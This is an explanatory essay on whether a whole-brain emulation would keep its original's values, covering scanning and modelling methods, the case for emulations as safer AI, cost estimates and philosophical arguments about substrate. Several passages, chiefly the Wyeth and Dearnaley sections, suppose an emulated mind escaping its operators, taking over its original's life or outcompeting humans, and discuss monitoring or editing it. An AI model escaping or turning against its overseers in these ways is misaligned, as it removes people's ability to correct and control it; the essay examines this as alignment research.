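# Would an emulated human keep its values after changing substrate?

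## What is an emulated human, and what are its values?

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain that reproduces the brain's internal workings well enough to behave as that person would. People often call the process of making one "uploading". *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) laid out an early technical roadmap. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons for interest in the idea: basic neuroscience, faster testing of psychiatric treatments, and the hope that AI systems built like human brains would be easier to align with human values.

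That hope assumes that a person's values would survive a change of substrate, the physical material that carries out a mind's processes, such as a change from neurons to computer chips. The technical literature mostly does not examine this assumption. Sandberg and Bostrom declined to examine their own criteria for mental states and personal identity, and Zanichelli and colleagues exclude personality preservation from their scope. Evidence therefore has to come chiefly from how drugs, implanted electrodes, injury and disease affect the values of living people, and from philosophical work on minds and personal identity.

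### How an emulation would be made

In the process Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers would first record the brain's activity while the person is alive, so that they could later tune the model's neurons and check them against real ones. This step currently yields little in humans, because single-neuron recordings cover only tiny volumes of the brain in clinical patients. A human emulation would therefore have to rely mostly on the brain's structure.

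Technicians would then fix the brain chemically, which locks its fine structure in place, and remove it for slicing. The procedure destroys the brain, so on this route the original (the biological person whose brain supplies the scan) does not live on beside the emulation. If the scan has to wait, the fixed brain must be stored. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, note that fixed tissue can keep its shape in fluid for decades, but antibodies gradually become less able to bind to some of its molecules. They offer a protocol for storing whole fixed brains in the cold instead. A fixed brain has no electrical activity, but McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out in *Structural brain preservation* (2024) that long-term memory and personality survive pauses in that activity, which suggests that lasting structure carries them.

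Machines would cut the brain into sections, often just tens of nanometers thick, and image each one with an electron microscope. Software would trace the neurons from section to section, and people would correct its mistakes. This would produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Of these, 70.5% agreed that connectivity patterns and synaptic strengths primarily maintain long-term memories, but there was no consensus on which features or scales are critical. The question was about memory, and values may depend on more than that.

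Running a connectome also requires a model of how each neuron behaves. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) describes a digital neuron as a formula for how a neuron responds to its inputs, with adjustable parameters such as how fast it recovers after firing and how strong each synapse is. Even a single digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these parameters. Modelers adjust them until the digital neuron's output resembles that of neurons in laboratory experiments, a process called model fitting, but many different settings can produce the same activity. To get around this problem, *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how many pieces of tissue respond to stimulation, scanning the same pieces in molecular detail, and training a system to predict the responses from the scans. The paired recordings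 and scans needed for this training do not yet exist.

Kording and colleagues also warn that a static snapshot of the brain will not show the momentary state of its neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that alter the responses of many neurons at once. Someone would have to estimate that state before switching the model on, and a poor estimate might start the emulation in a mood the original rarely had. The model also needs update rules, which determine how activity and chemistry change synapses and neurons over time, and so govern learning. An emulation with a perfect connectome but the wrong update rules could match the original at first and then learn differently.

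Sandberg and Bostrom describe three linked programs for running the finished model. A brain emulator produces motor signals. A body simulator turns those signals into movement and sends back sensation, perhaps with information about internal states such as blood glucose. An environment simulator supplies a world for the body to act in. A robot in the physical world could replace the simulated body. Early versions could be crude, but Sandberg and Bostrom note that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days, so a brain running without a body would probably not stay well for long. So far researchers have carried out parts of this sequence in small animals, including the fruit-fly simulation in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*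 estimates that a human emulation is likely a few decades away.

### Emulation and imitation

A chatbot trained on someone's letters and messages might also talk like that person. Sandberg and Bostrom give the difference a mathematical form. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O its output. One rule, f, changes the state from moment to moment, and another, g, turns the state into output:

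x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own rules F and G, *simulates* the first if the same inputs lead to the same outputs, within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one translation between the states of the two systems. Applied strictly, the definition would rule out brains. Their activity is probably chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start grow until two copies diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the emulation stay within the range of behavior expected from the original under the same noise.

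Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, because the diary is full of both. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains far less information than its writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. This gap also affects values. A diary records what its writer was willing to write down about situations that actually arose, so it may give little guidance to what the writer would do with a new kind of power or temptation.

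"Emulation" describes how a model works, not how accurate it is. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, so a crude emulation could resemble the original person less than a good chatbot does. Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria for success also leave room for error. Their "individual brain emulation" must retain most of the original's memories and skills, and its activity must resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's. A model could meet these criteria and still have noticeably different priorities from the original. A more demanding criterion is a personalized Turing test, in which people who know the original cannot tell whose responses they are reading. But this tests behavior, and those people may never have seen the original's most important behavior.

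### What "values" can mean

The word "values" covers several things, and an emulation could keep some of them without the others. An impulse is a desire that moves a person to act, whether or not the person approves of it. A gambler who hates gambling still feels the urge to place another bet. An endorsed value is something a person cares about and, on reflection, wants to keep caring about. The same gambler may care in this way about keeping the family's house.

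Psychologists divide the ground differently. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, define personality as a person's characteristic and relatively stable patterns of feeling, behavior, thought and desire. They adopt an account with three layers, which they take from the psychologists McAdams and Pals:

- **Dispositional traits** are broad tendencies that show up across many situations. The best-known list, the Big Five, consists of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness.
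- **Characteristic adaptations** include goals, values, styles of attachment to other people, and moral attitudes. They belong to particular times, situations and social roles.
- **Narrative identity** is the life story through which a person connects the past, the present and an imagined future, and which may give that person a sense of unity and purpose.

Goals and moral commitments belong to the middle layer, but the other two layers, traits and life story, affect how a person acts on them. Two people may be equally committed to honesty, while the more agreeable one tells fewer hard truths. A man may keep his promise to stay sober mainly because of the story he tells about his drinking years. An emulation that kept the commitment but lost the trait or the story might act on it differently.

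Impulses and endorsed values are not separate layers. A strong impulse may express a trait or come from an impulse control disorder, which Wilt and colleagues leave outside their framework. Endorsement is an attitude a person can take toward something in any layer. For example, a shy woman may be content with her shyness or want to lose it.

Researchers have studied some layers much more than others. The review by Wilt and colleagues covers deep brain stimulation (DBS), a treatment in which implanted electrodes deliver adjustable electrical pulses to a chosen part of the brain. The quantitative studies in it measured almost only traits. Few examined goals and values, and work on life stories had only begun. When such a study reports stable personality, it may have shown that patients remained as extraverted as before without testing whether they still cared about the same things.

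### Three ways of keeping values

Ruth is cautious and proud of it, and she is devoted to her son Daniel. After her death, a company scans her brain and runs the emulation. The claim that the emulation has kept her values could mean that in any given situation it makes a choice Ruth might have made. It could also mean that, on reflection, it endorses what Ruth endorsed. Or it could mean that it cares about the same particular people, so that Daniel himself matters to it and another young man could not take his place.

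Suppose the emulation turns down a risky investment, as Ruth would have, but regards its caution as a nervous habit and wants the engineers to remove it. It still makes Ruth's choices but no longer endorses the caution behind them. Now suppose an error in the model's dopamine system makes risk thrilling. The emulation gambles away Daniel's inheritance and is horrified each time it stops to think. It still loves him and believes in prudence, but it no longer chooses as Ruth did. In a third version, the emulation stays careful, believes parents should put their children first, and sends Daniel money every month, but it feels no more when it hears his voice than when it hears a stranger's. It would pass almost any outside test, and Daniel might be the only person to notice that its affection was gone.

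A bank deciding whether to trust the emulation with money would care mostly about its choices, while Daniel would care more about the attachment. Existing proposals for measurement do not settle which should count. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match the real person's. They would measure it by comparing scores on a battery of tests, many of which cover memory, language, planning and other skills. They aim for likeness rather than improvement, so an emulation of a person with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. By the same reasoning, a faithful emulation of a cruel person would be cruel.

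### Three sources of change

A *copying error* is a difference between the emulation and the original caused by missing or wrong detail in the scan or the model. In the notation above, either the starting state x(0) or the rule f is wrong. Linssen and Koene give the example of synapses that the reconstruction software misses. Even if such omissions are rare relative to the volume of tissue, they may add up and erase or distort memories, much as amnesia does. If the lost memories were of Daniel's childhood, Ruth's attachment might weaken while her principles stayed intact.

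*Changed conditions* are differences caused by what an accurate copy is given after it is made, such as a new body, speed or social position. Here x(0) and f are right, but the input I is new. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a mild case in which an emulation without the original's spinal cord might need months of subjective time to adapt to a generic replacement, with its simulated body essentially paralyzed until then. They expect personal identity to survive this, since people with spinal injuries keep theirs.

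*Value drift* is gradual change in values through later experience, learning or modification. The state x changes over time, as it does in everyone, and Ruth would not have had exactly the same values at eighty as at sixty. Deliberate editing of the emulation, by its operators or by itself, also counts as value drift.

Changed conditions can cause drift, so there is no sharp boundary between the two. If Ruth herself would have changed in the same way under the same conditions, the copying is not at fault. Linssen and Koene expect personality, needs, desires and goals to shift once someone has left a biological body, and they suggest giving the first tests directly after the upload, before the shift obscures the comparison. Early testing would limit the effect of drift, but it could not eliminate the effect of changed conditions, because the emulation would already be in a new body when it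 took the tests.

Evidence about copying errors comes mainly from people whose brains have changed physically while their lives otherwise went on. They include patients with brain injuries or dementia, and those treated with deep brain stimulation or dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors. These cases give some indication of which details a model could get wrong without disturbing a person's values. The closest evidence about changed conditions concerns bodily injury, isolation and shifts in hormones. Hormones can fall under either heading, since omitting one from the model by mistake is a copying error, while deliberately setting it at a new level is a change in conditions. Studies that follow people through adulthood provide evidence about drift, but it is weaker because none of their subjects lived for centuries, ran at many times normal speed or could edit their own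 brains.

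## Why might an emulated human be safer than other AI?

Aligning an AI system, or getting it to pursue the goals people want it to pursue, is hard partly because nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, and a machine might follow a faulty description to disastrous extremes. Emulation seems to avoid this problem because its builders would copy a brain that already had human values, without having to describe or even understand them.

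In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed several ways to give a machine good motives. Developers could write the values in directly, confine the machine's goals to a small part of the world, or give it a procedure for working out what people value. They could also start with a creature that already has good motives and make it smarter, which Bostrom calls augmentation. *Superintelligence 14*, part of an online reading guide to the book, gives brain emulation as the example of augmentation.

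*Superintelligence 27*, a later part of the guide, summarizes three safety advantages of emulation that Bostrom considered but doubted: people already know roughly how humans perform, emulations would inherit human values, and the rise to superhuman ability might be slower. On values, he noted that humans are often not very nice, and that copying values might take a more accurate emulation than copying the ability to do useful work. A company could therefore stop improving its emulations once they were profitable, while their values were still wrong. He also expected that a world with emulations would later build other AI, and so would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. He thought emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but was unsure whether it would reduce the total risk.

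According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Eth argued in 2017 that emulation is likely the best path to safe human-level AI, especially if the people emulated are particularly moral. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites a workshop that rated emulation as potentially the most impactful neuroscience-related approach to AI safety, but the least feasible.

### What trusted emulations could do

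Operators could copy an emulation like any other software and, with suitable hardware, run it faster than a biological brain. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue among researchers, discusses a plan by davidad, who thinks it might produce human uploads before 2040 with unlimited funding. Uploads are attractive because society could run its alignment researchers faster instead of trying to make each one more productive. AI companies hope to give the same research to language models, but people might have more reason to trust an emulated researcher's intentions.

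Supporters see wider benefits too. Developers could ask emulated people to check an AI system's decisions far more often than they could ask biological people. Emulations would share some of the advantages of advanced AI, such as speed and easy copying, so a hostile AI would have less of an edge over its opponents. Companies might also have less reason to build other AI if emulations could already do the work. A society with emulations might have learned to police large computers, because emulated criminals could run on them and owners could hold emulated people captive in them.

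These arguments assume that emulations would be cheap enough to run in large numbers. Some of the effects could also reduce safety, because a world with many emulations would build more computers and its economy would grow faster, both of which would help the developers of other AI.

### Wyeth's claims about sufficiency and necessity

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth (2025) uses emulation as proof that a more intelligent agent can be aligned with a less intelligent one. He argues that if someone scanned his brain and ran the copy faster, the copy would be more capable than he is but would still care about him. Both would want to protect his family and help prevent human extinction. He makes an exception for mistreatment. If the original forced the copy to work constantly for no reward, the copy might try to escape and take over the original's life.

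Wyeth then distinguishes upload sufficiency, the idea that an emulation would be aligned with its original, from upload necessity, the idea that nothing else would be. Each has a weak and a strong version.

| Claim | Definition | Wyeth's view |
|---|---|---|
| Weak sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. | He believes it confidently, for psychologically normal people. |
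| Strong sufficiency | Near-perfect alignment between emulation and original is possible, even with the emulation acting purely on the original's earlier wishes. | He thinks it roughly holds for some people but not all. |
| Weak necessity | It is very hard in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person unless it is built around an emulation of that person. | He favors it, having never seen a convincing alternative. |
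| Strong necessity | It is impossible to build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation. | He finds it plausible, with a decent chance that it holds for nearly everyone. |

To illustrate weak sufficiency, Wyeth imagines an emulation that has become the most powerful agent in the world. He expects it to protect its original and try to improve her life, as long as its own basic needs are met. Operators could break this bond, for example by running the emulation 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane. Strong sufficiency is more fragile, since torture could turn almost any emulation against its original. Wyeth also suspects that near-perfect alignment would eventually decay as the two diverged.

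Wyeth illustrates necessity with an AI that learns a person's goals by watching her. If the method worked, weak necessity implies that the AI's model of her would be so detailed that it was effectively an emulation. Wyeth acknowledges that completely selfless people are a possible counterexample. Two such people might want exactly the same things for the world, so an emulation of either could serve both.

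An emulation could have the original's values without being loyal to the original. Suppose Ruth survives her scan and wants to spend her old age living next door to Daniel. An emulation that copied this desire perfectly would want the house for itself, and could become her rival. Wyeth calls such values indexical, because they refer to a particular person, place and time. He thinks they could be re-centered on the emulation, but that this might fail for people whose values are strongly indexical.

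Public safety requires more than loyalty to one person. Wyeth rejects the idea of aligning AI with "human values" in general and argues only for aligning one agent with one person. Even if an emulation served its original perfectly, everyone else would be safe only if the original wished them well. And after a destructive scan, there would be no living original to be loyal to. (Wyeth's own plan avoids this by training the emulation on a living person's behavior and brain recordings.)

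### The argument in steps

The safety case can be written as five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI much more capable than humans will be dangerous unless it has good values.
2. Nobody knows how to give good values reliably to an AI built from scratch.
3. Some people have values good enough that others could trust them with great power.
4. **An emulation of such a person would keep that person's values after the transfer.**
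5. Emulations could arrive in time and at a bearable cost, without first making other AI more dangerous.
6. Therefore, emulating trusted people is a safer route to very capable AI than building it from scratch.

The objections below would matter even if the premise in bold were true.

### Humans are not aligned with one another

A perfect copy of a dangerous person would be dangerous. Roger Dearnaley (2023) observes in *3. Uploading* that Joseph Stalin had human values but was not aligned with the citizens he ruled. Most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, but they also want things for themselves, which is why societies need locks and police. In Dearnaley's view, a truly aligned agent would have no self-interest, and even very good parents are not that selfless toward their own children.

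Laws can restrain people of ordinary ability, but they might not restrain emulations that could copy, speed up and upgrade themselves. Emulations would also compete with one another, so a decent person who uploaded early could lose to a ruthless one who upgraded further. Dearnaley concludes that supporters have the order backwards, and that society would need aligned AI first to police the emulations. Emulations could also do harm without being cruel. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that fast, easily copied minds could end up with all the income that biological humans live on.

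*NeuroAI for AI Safety* argues that emulations only need to be safer than the alternatives, though it concedes that they might inherit aggression and a desire for power along with the better motives. An emulated politician with ordinary vanity may be a poor choice of ruler, but people understand vanity and have long experience of guarding against it. They have no such experience with the motives of an entirely new kind of mind.

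Another reply is to choose carefully whom to emulate first. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues for a thorough selection process and for structures to hold the emulation accountable. It also raises the legal problem that the original might sign a contract with the researchers that the emulation had no part in signing. Wyeth would choose the early batches partly for their skill in philosophy, so that they would not lock in a mistaken view of what is good. A commenter on his post replied that such a group would be unrepresentative, for example by including too many atheists, and that many people would therefore oppose it.

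Wyeth would also emulate more than ten people once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. If a few turned out to be sociopaths, the others could band together to enforce norms, as people do now. This would work best if no emulation could gain a large lead in speed or number of copies. A commenter on Dearnaley's post proposed the harsher safeguard of directly editing and monitoring the emulation's brain. The commenter admitted that experimenting on a captive, humanlike mind would be dystopian, but would accept it if human survival were at stake.

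Careful selection seems the most practical of these replies, but it depends heavily on the premise in bold. Interviews and background checks would show what the candidate was like before the scan. If the transfer changed the candidate's values, the selectors could not rely on those findings to judge the emulation.

### Partial emulations could speed up other AI

Researchers would have to learn a great deal about the brain before they could emulate all of it. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that this knowledge would be the main danger. At each stage, researchers would be able to imitate some parts of the brain but not others. Weak partial emulations would leave the project far from its goal, while AI companies would probably use powerful ones to build more capable systems that lacked the rest of a human's makeup. On this view, the research does harm until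 it fully succeeds, and it is more likely to stall partway. Bostrom had a similar worry about neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the brain's design without copying a particular person.

Machine learning could make the problem worse. Researchers who did not know how some part of the brain works might train a substitute for it, and a substitute that performs well is easier to find than one that works the way the human part does. The result might resemble a person for thirty seconds and then slowly diverge as its artificial parts learned differently from the parts they replaced. A secret project could in principle keep its partial results from AI companies, but it would have to stay secret through many years of work by a large staff.

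In the discussion below the post, Steven Byrnes, who advocates large connectome projects, replied that it matters which part of the brain researchers study. He thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that discovering it would help people build powerful AI. But he thinks human drives such as loneliness and compassion depend on a separate system of a few thousand distinctive groups of neurons. Scientists characterize about ten of these groups a year. A connectome would help them choose which to study next, and the results might show how to give an AI kinder motives. But this is a reason to map the brain rather than emulate it, and Byrnes agreed that a project to fully emulate a human would probably be harmful.

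*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo posted on the forum LessWrong under the name djbinder, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would speed up AI by only about a day. The calculation assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days. The estimate is reassuring about modest grants, but less so about a project that comes close to success, because that project would have learned far more about how the brain works than past neuroscience has.

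### Emulations may come too late and cost too much

The same memo gives the most detailed case that emulations would not be ready in time. Schons optimistically estimates that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but allows for a delay of another 20 to 50 years. In contrast, djbinder expects human-level AI probably within five to ten years.

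Advanced AI could then take over much of the emulation research, but several slow physical steps would remain, and most would have to happen in sequence:

- **Learning how neurons change over time** would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of lab-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature.
- **Testing the method on at least one mouse** would take 2 to 4 months.
- **Scanning a human brain** would take another 2 to 4 months. Even a one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes, and a three-month scan would need about four times as many.

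The memo's estimate for the total is roughly six months if almost everything works the first time, but more realistically over a year. The first step may be the hardest to speed up, because small errors in the update rules could alter the emulation's personality.

A simple emulation program would update all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, and moving that much data would take at least 400,000 H100s, powerful AI chips made by Nvidia. But neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so almost all of those updates would change nothing. A better program would update a synapse only when a signal reached it. The main limit would then be memory, because the chips must store every synapse whether or not it is active.

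With the extra data needed for learning, the synapses would fill about 5 petabytes. Storing some numbers less precisely would reduce this to about 3.5 petabytes, and deleting the weakest synapses might reduce it to about 2. Each H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) would fill 25,000 of them, close to the memo's central figure of 20,000. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. The full range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, or $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The central price assumes that the weakest synapses can be deleted, but nobody has checked whether a detailed brain simulation still works without them, and they might matter to the person's values.

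For this money, the emulation would run at most about five times faster than a biological person. An hour of its work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

The price is less of an obstacle if society needs only a few trusted emulations. At $40,000 an hour, running one for a year would cost about $350 million, which a government could afford for an important oversight role. Chips will probably also get cheaper. The delay is harder to overcome, because competitors could keep improving other AI while the emulation team grew neurons and scanned mice. Wyeth accepts that emulations would probably be much less efficient than other AI, and he would like a pause on the more dangerous kinds of AI research. According to the memo, the case for emulation is strongest under a global moratorium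 on AI development, but there is only a 1% chance both that such a moratorium happens and that emulations are useful enough to matter.

A more modest proposal is for researchers to study an emulation as an example of human values while designing other AI. This might take only a few emulations, but djbinder doubts that it would take any, because language models trained on vast amounts of human writing already carry much information about what people value, and researchers can interview and study living people without destroying their brains. Wyeth thinks this kind of evidence would be incomplete, because a person's values may be about as complex as her whole mind, so running her mind may be the only way to find out exactly what she would want in a new situation.

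Even if a language model knows enough about human values, it may not be moved by them. It might correctly predict that Ruth would give up her savings for Daniel and still not care about Daniel. An emulation may add little information about human values beyond what language models and living people already provide. Its distinctive advantage would be caring about the same things as the original person.

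## Would an exact copy have the same values?

Suppose the scan of Ruth's brain captured everything that mattered and the engineers modeled it correctly. The copy's starting state x(0) and its rule f then match hers, and the only remaining difference is that chips do what neurons did. A real scan is unlikely to be this good, but imagining one isolates the effect of substrate. If Ruth's values would disappear even in this case, better scanning could not preserve them.

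Functionalism implies that they would survive. It is the view that what makes something a particular mental state is its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, whatever material it occurs in. Applied to values, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To value something is to be disposed to feel, judge and choose in certain ways about it.
2. These dispositions depend on the brain's causal organization, the pattern in which its states bring about one another and, eventually, behavior.
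3. An exact copy has the same causal organization.
4. Therefore, an exact copy has the same values.

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), the philosopher David Chalmers considers which properties of a system would survive if someone replaced its parts but kept the same pattern of causes and effects among them. Digestion would not survive, because metal parts that interacted in the same pattern as a stomach's would not break down food. Chalmers argues that belief, learning and perception would survive, because a state is a belief if it plays the right role among other states. Values seem to be like beliefs in this respect. Ruth's caution is largely a causal chain in which a risky investment makes her worry, the worry makes her look for what could go wrong, and what she finds makes her refuse. A system with all the same causal links would be cautious in the same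 way.

Matching Ruth's behavior would not be enough to give a copy her values. In a 2026 podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every conversation a person could type in an hour, with replies that programmers wrote in advance. It could chat like a person just by looking up replies, and any caution in them would be the programmers'. A recording of Ruth's brain activity would not be enough either, because Chalmers requires a copy's states to lead reliably to the right next states even in situations that never arise. Such situations matter for values because Ruth's honesty includes what she would have done if someone had offered her a bribe.

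Chalmers makes an exception for states that depend partly on the outside world. For example, Ruth cannot know that Daniel is at home if he is out, whatever is happening in her brain. Her love for him may also depend partly on him. If operators placed the copy in a simulated world with a simulated Daniel, it could love someone who was not her son, even if its brain worked exactly as hers did.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

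The word "feel" in the first premise is ambiguous. Fear has a causal role, such as sharpening attention and prompting escape, but there is also what fear is like for the person who has it. Philosophers call this second aspect phenomenal consciousness, or simply experience. A copy with the same organization has the same causal roles by definition. It takes a separate argument to show that it has the same experiences, and Chalmers gave one in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). ("Qualia" are the qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.)

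He imagines replacing one of his neurons with a silicon chip. Tiny converters turn the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital form, the chip computes the neuron's response, and more converters turn the result back into signals that the neighboring neurons can use. Next he replaces a neighbor and connects the two chips directly, with no converters between them. He continues until no neurons are left.

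The thought experiment assumes, rather than shows, that the person behaves normally throughout. If every chip responds exactly as its neuron would have, the brain sends the same commands to the muscles. The argument gives no evidence that such chips are possible.

The neuron-replacement argument does support a conclusion about experience. If the all-silicon brain felt nothing, experience must have vanished suddenly or faded away somewhere along the series. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron made the difference between a rich mental life and none, and no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that. If it faded, someone halfway along the series would have only faint experiences. Chalmers calls him Joe and imagines him watching a basketball game, exclaiming about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiencing only a tepid pink. Joe is sane, attentive and reasoning well,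 yet wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that the experience never faded.

A second version is meant to show that the silicon brain would not have different experiences either. Chalmers imagines installing a silicon backup for a small part of his brain, no more than a tenth, and a switch that changes which one is in use. If silicon made red things look blue, flipping the switch back and forth would make the apple on his desk look red, then blue, then red again. But he would never notice, because the organization of his brain would stay the same.

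The same reasoning applies to Ruth's feelings for Daniel. Anyone who thinks her love would fade as silicon replaced her neurons must accept that, halfway through the replacement, she would sincerely say that she loved him as much as ever and be mistaken. The philosopher John Searle described a more frightening case, in which a patient realizes that he is going blind but hears his own voice say, outside his control, that he sees a red object. Ruth would similarly feel her love fading and be unable to warn her son. Chalmers replies that such a patient would need new beliefs and desires, and that nothing in the brain could correspond to them, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did. If he is right, an exact copy could not have hidden desires that the original lacked.

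Chalmers argues that this conclusion is plausible but does not claim to have proved it. His argument assumes that rational, attentive people can notice large changes in their experience, and the evidence for that comes from people with ordinary brains. Someone who would distrust a robot's reports about its feelings may see little reason to trust Joe's. The argument also does not directly cover emulations that run fast, as many of the hoped-for uses require. A circuit that runs much faster than the neurons around it cannot simply replace some of them, so the experiment would have to use a slowed-down version of a fast copy. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone changed experience, but he cannot rule it out.

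### Simulation and duplication

Searle's better-known objection is that simulating something does not duplicate it. He observed that a computer model of a hurricane gets nobody wet and a model oven will not cook a turkey, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel recounts in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* (2026). By the same logic, a model of Ruth's brain would represent her love for Daniel without anything in the computer loving him.

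Whether this is right depends on what kind of thing love is. A simulated hurricane has no wind, so it isn't a hurricane, but a simulated calculator really does add, as a commenter notes in the discussion of *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*. Chalmers similarly argues that the computer is a physical machine whose states cause one another in the same pattern as the brain's, so it reproduces every property that depends only on that pattern.

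Block thinks that reasoning may be like addition, which a computer can actually do, and consciousness like a rainstorm, which it can only simulate. He distinguishes a role, such as adding, from its realizer, the mechanism that carries it out. Gears and electrical relays can add equally well, but experience might require a particular kind of realizer. Although his article is titled *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026), Block told Carroll that neurons made of other materials might also support consciousness if their mechanisms were similar. He speculates that the mechanism required may be the brain's constant conversion of chemical signals into electrical ones and back. An ordinary chip would calculate the results of this process without carrying it out. Block sees no reason to favor either the computational view or the biological one, and gives each a 50% chance.

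Schwitzgebel responds to views of this kind in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026). He argues that intelligent aliens have plausibly evolved in many different materials, and that it would be a strange coincidence if only the ones built like us were conscious. Critics who accept that some other materials can support consciousness need to explain why computer chips are too different. They must also accept that consciousness makes no difference to learning, language, cooperation or planning, since an unconscious system could have all of these abilities to the same degree. Schwitzgebel thinks this puts the burden of proof on the critics, but he does not rule their view out.

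### Could chips do a neuron's job?

Other critics doubt that an exact copy on chips could exist. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he argues that computers can run the same software on different hardware only because engineers designed the two to be separate, and that evolution had no reason to separate them in the brain. For example, some neurons apparently fire to clear their own metabolic waste, so a perfect silicon substitute would need a metabolism too. Seth concludes that the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle", because nobody could make even the first chip.

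This is a bigger problem for a chip inside a living brain than for a full emulation. The chip would have to deal with real waste and neighboring cells. In an emulation the neighbors are simulated too, so the program only has to calculate when waste would build up and cause the neuron to fire. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) makes the general point that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Seth could repeat Searle's objection that calculating a metabolism is not the same as having one, but this casts doubt on whether the copy would have experiences rather than on what it would choose.

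Rosa Cao's argument casts more doubt on whether the copy would make the same choices. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), she doubts that anything very different from a brain could have a brain's organization, though she does not dispute Chalmers's principle that systems with the same organization have the same experiences. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle could be true even if only neurons, glia (the brain's other cells) and similar materials could ever be organized that way.

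Neurons do more than send all-or-nothing electrical pulses. They respond to substances such as nitric oxide that spread through the surrounding tissue, exchange signals with glia, and modify themselves as they work. A neuron that changes internally will respond differently next time, so Cao counts such changes as part of its output. A substitute that reproduced Ruth's pulses today but not these internal changes would eventually get the pulses wrong too.

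Cao argues that the brain's grayish-pink color plays no part in how it works, yet plausibly no collection of green materials has exactly the same functional properties. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green duplicate of the brain, and they might rule out a silicon one for the same reason.

An emulation would have to calculate the effects of nitric oxide, though it would not have to release any. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. A simulation that is possible in theory may therefore be impossible with the time and space available.

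How much this matters depends on how much of the detail values need. Chalmers notes that the molecules in a working brain change constantly, and he expects evolution to have made the brain's functions robust to such changes. Ruth stayed devoted to Daniel through decades of these changes. A copy could probably differ from her in many small ways and still share her values, though it would no longer be exact, and only experiments could show which differences are harmless. Cao is open to the idea that other materials could reproduce very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because fewer of a neuron's properties matter for those abilities. Values are probably harder to reproduce, because something like devotion to a child can affect almost any decision and depends on memory, mood and learning.

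### Does valuing require feeling?

If Cao is right, an emulation might not choose as Ruth would. If only Searle's or Block's doubts are right, it would choose as she would but might feel nothing. The emulation described earlier, which sent Daniel money but was unmoved by his voice, had a flawed model, and Daniel might have noticed. An exact but unconscious copy would brighten at his voice, worry aloud about his health and say that it loved him, so he would notice no difference from Ruth.

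There is a good case that this copy would have Ruth's values. Caring about Daniel means paying attention to news of him, planning around his needs, giving things up for him, regretting letting him down, and wanting to go on caring. The copy does all of this. People also keep their values while they feel nothing, as Ruth still loved Daniel when she was under general anesthesia.

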